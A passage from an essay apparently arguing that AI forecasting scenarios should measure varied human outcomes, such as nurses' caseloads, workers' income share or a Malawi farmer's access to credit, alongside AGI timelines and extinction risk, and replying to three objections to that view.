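A scenario in that tradition might still include powerful AI, but it would report different results, such as how many patients a nurse can treat well with AI's help or whether a village can change a system it dislikes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that researchers already dispute the values behind claims about AGI. People who disagree about what AI is for will also disagree about which changes count as progress.

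The choice of measure affects what looks like success, so different forecasts could all be right about the same economy. In Restrepo's model, a forecaster who tracked total wages would report that workers do well, while one who tracked their share of income would report a collapse. A third might ask whether people still felt needed, a question Restrepo also raises because work has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped.

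There are good objections to this position. A scenario's predictions about nursing hardly matter if AI kills everyone in 2030. A group could also protect itself from any disappointing forecast by choosing an outcome it was sure to influence. And listing more outcomes doesn't give anyone more power over them.

The first objection justifies keeping extinction on the list, but not leaving everything else off. The second can be met by choosing the outcomes in advance and defining them precisely enough that a forecast can fail. The third is correct about power but leaves out how people write scenarios. A writer predicting when a superhuman coder will arrive has to think about chips, algorithms and a few companies, while one predicting whether the farmer in Malawi can still borrow money for seed in 2030 has to work out what the lender wants, what the regulator allows, and what she and her neighbours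 do if the lender refuses.
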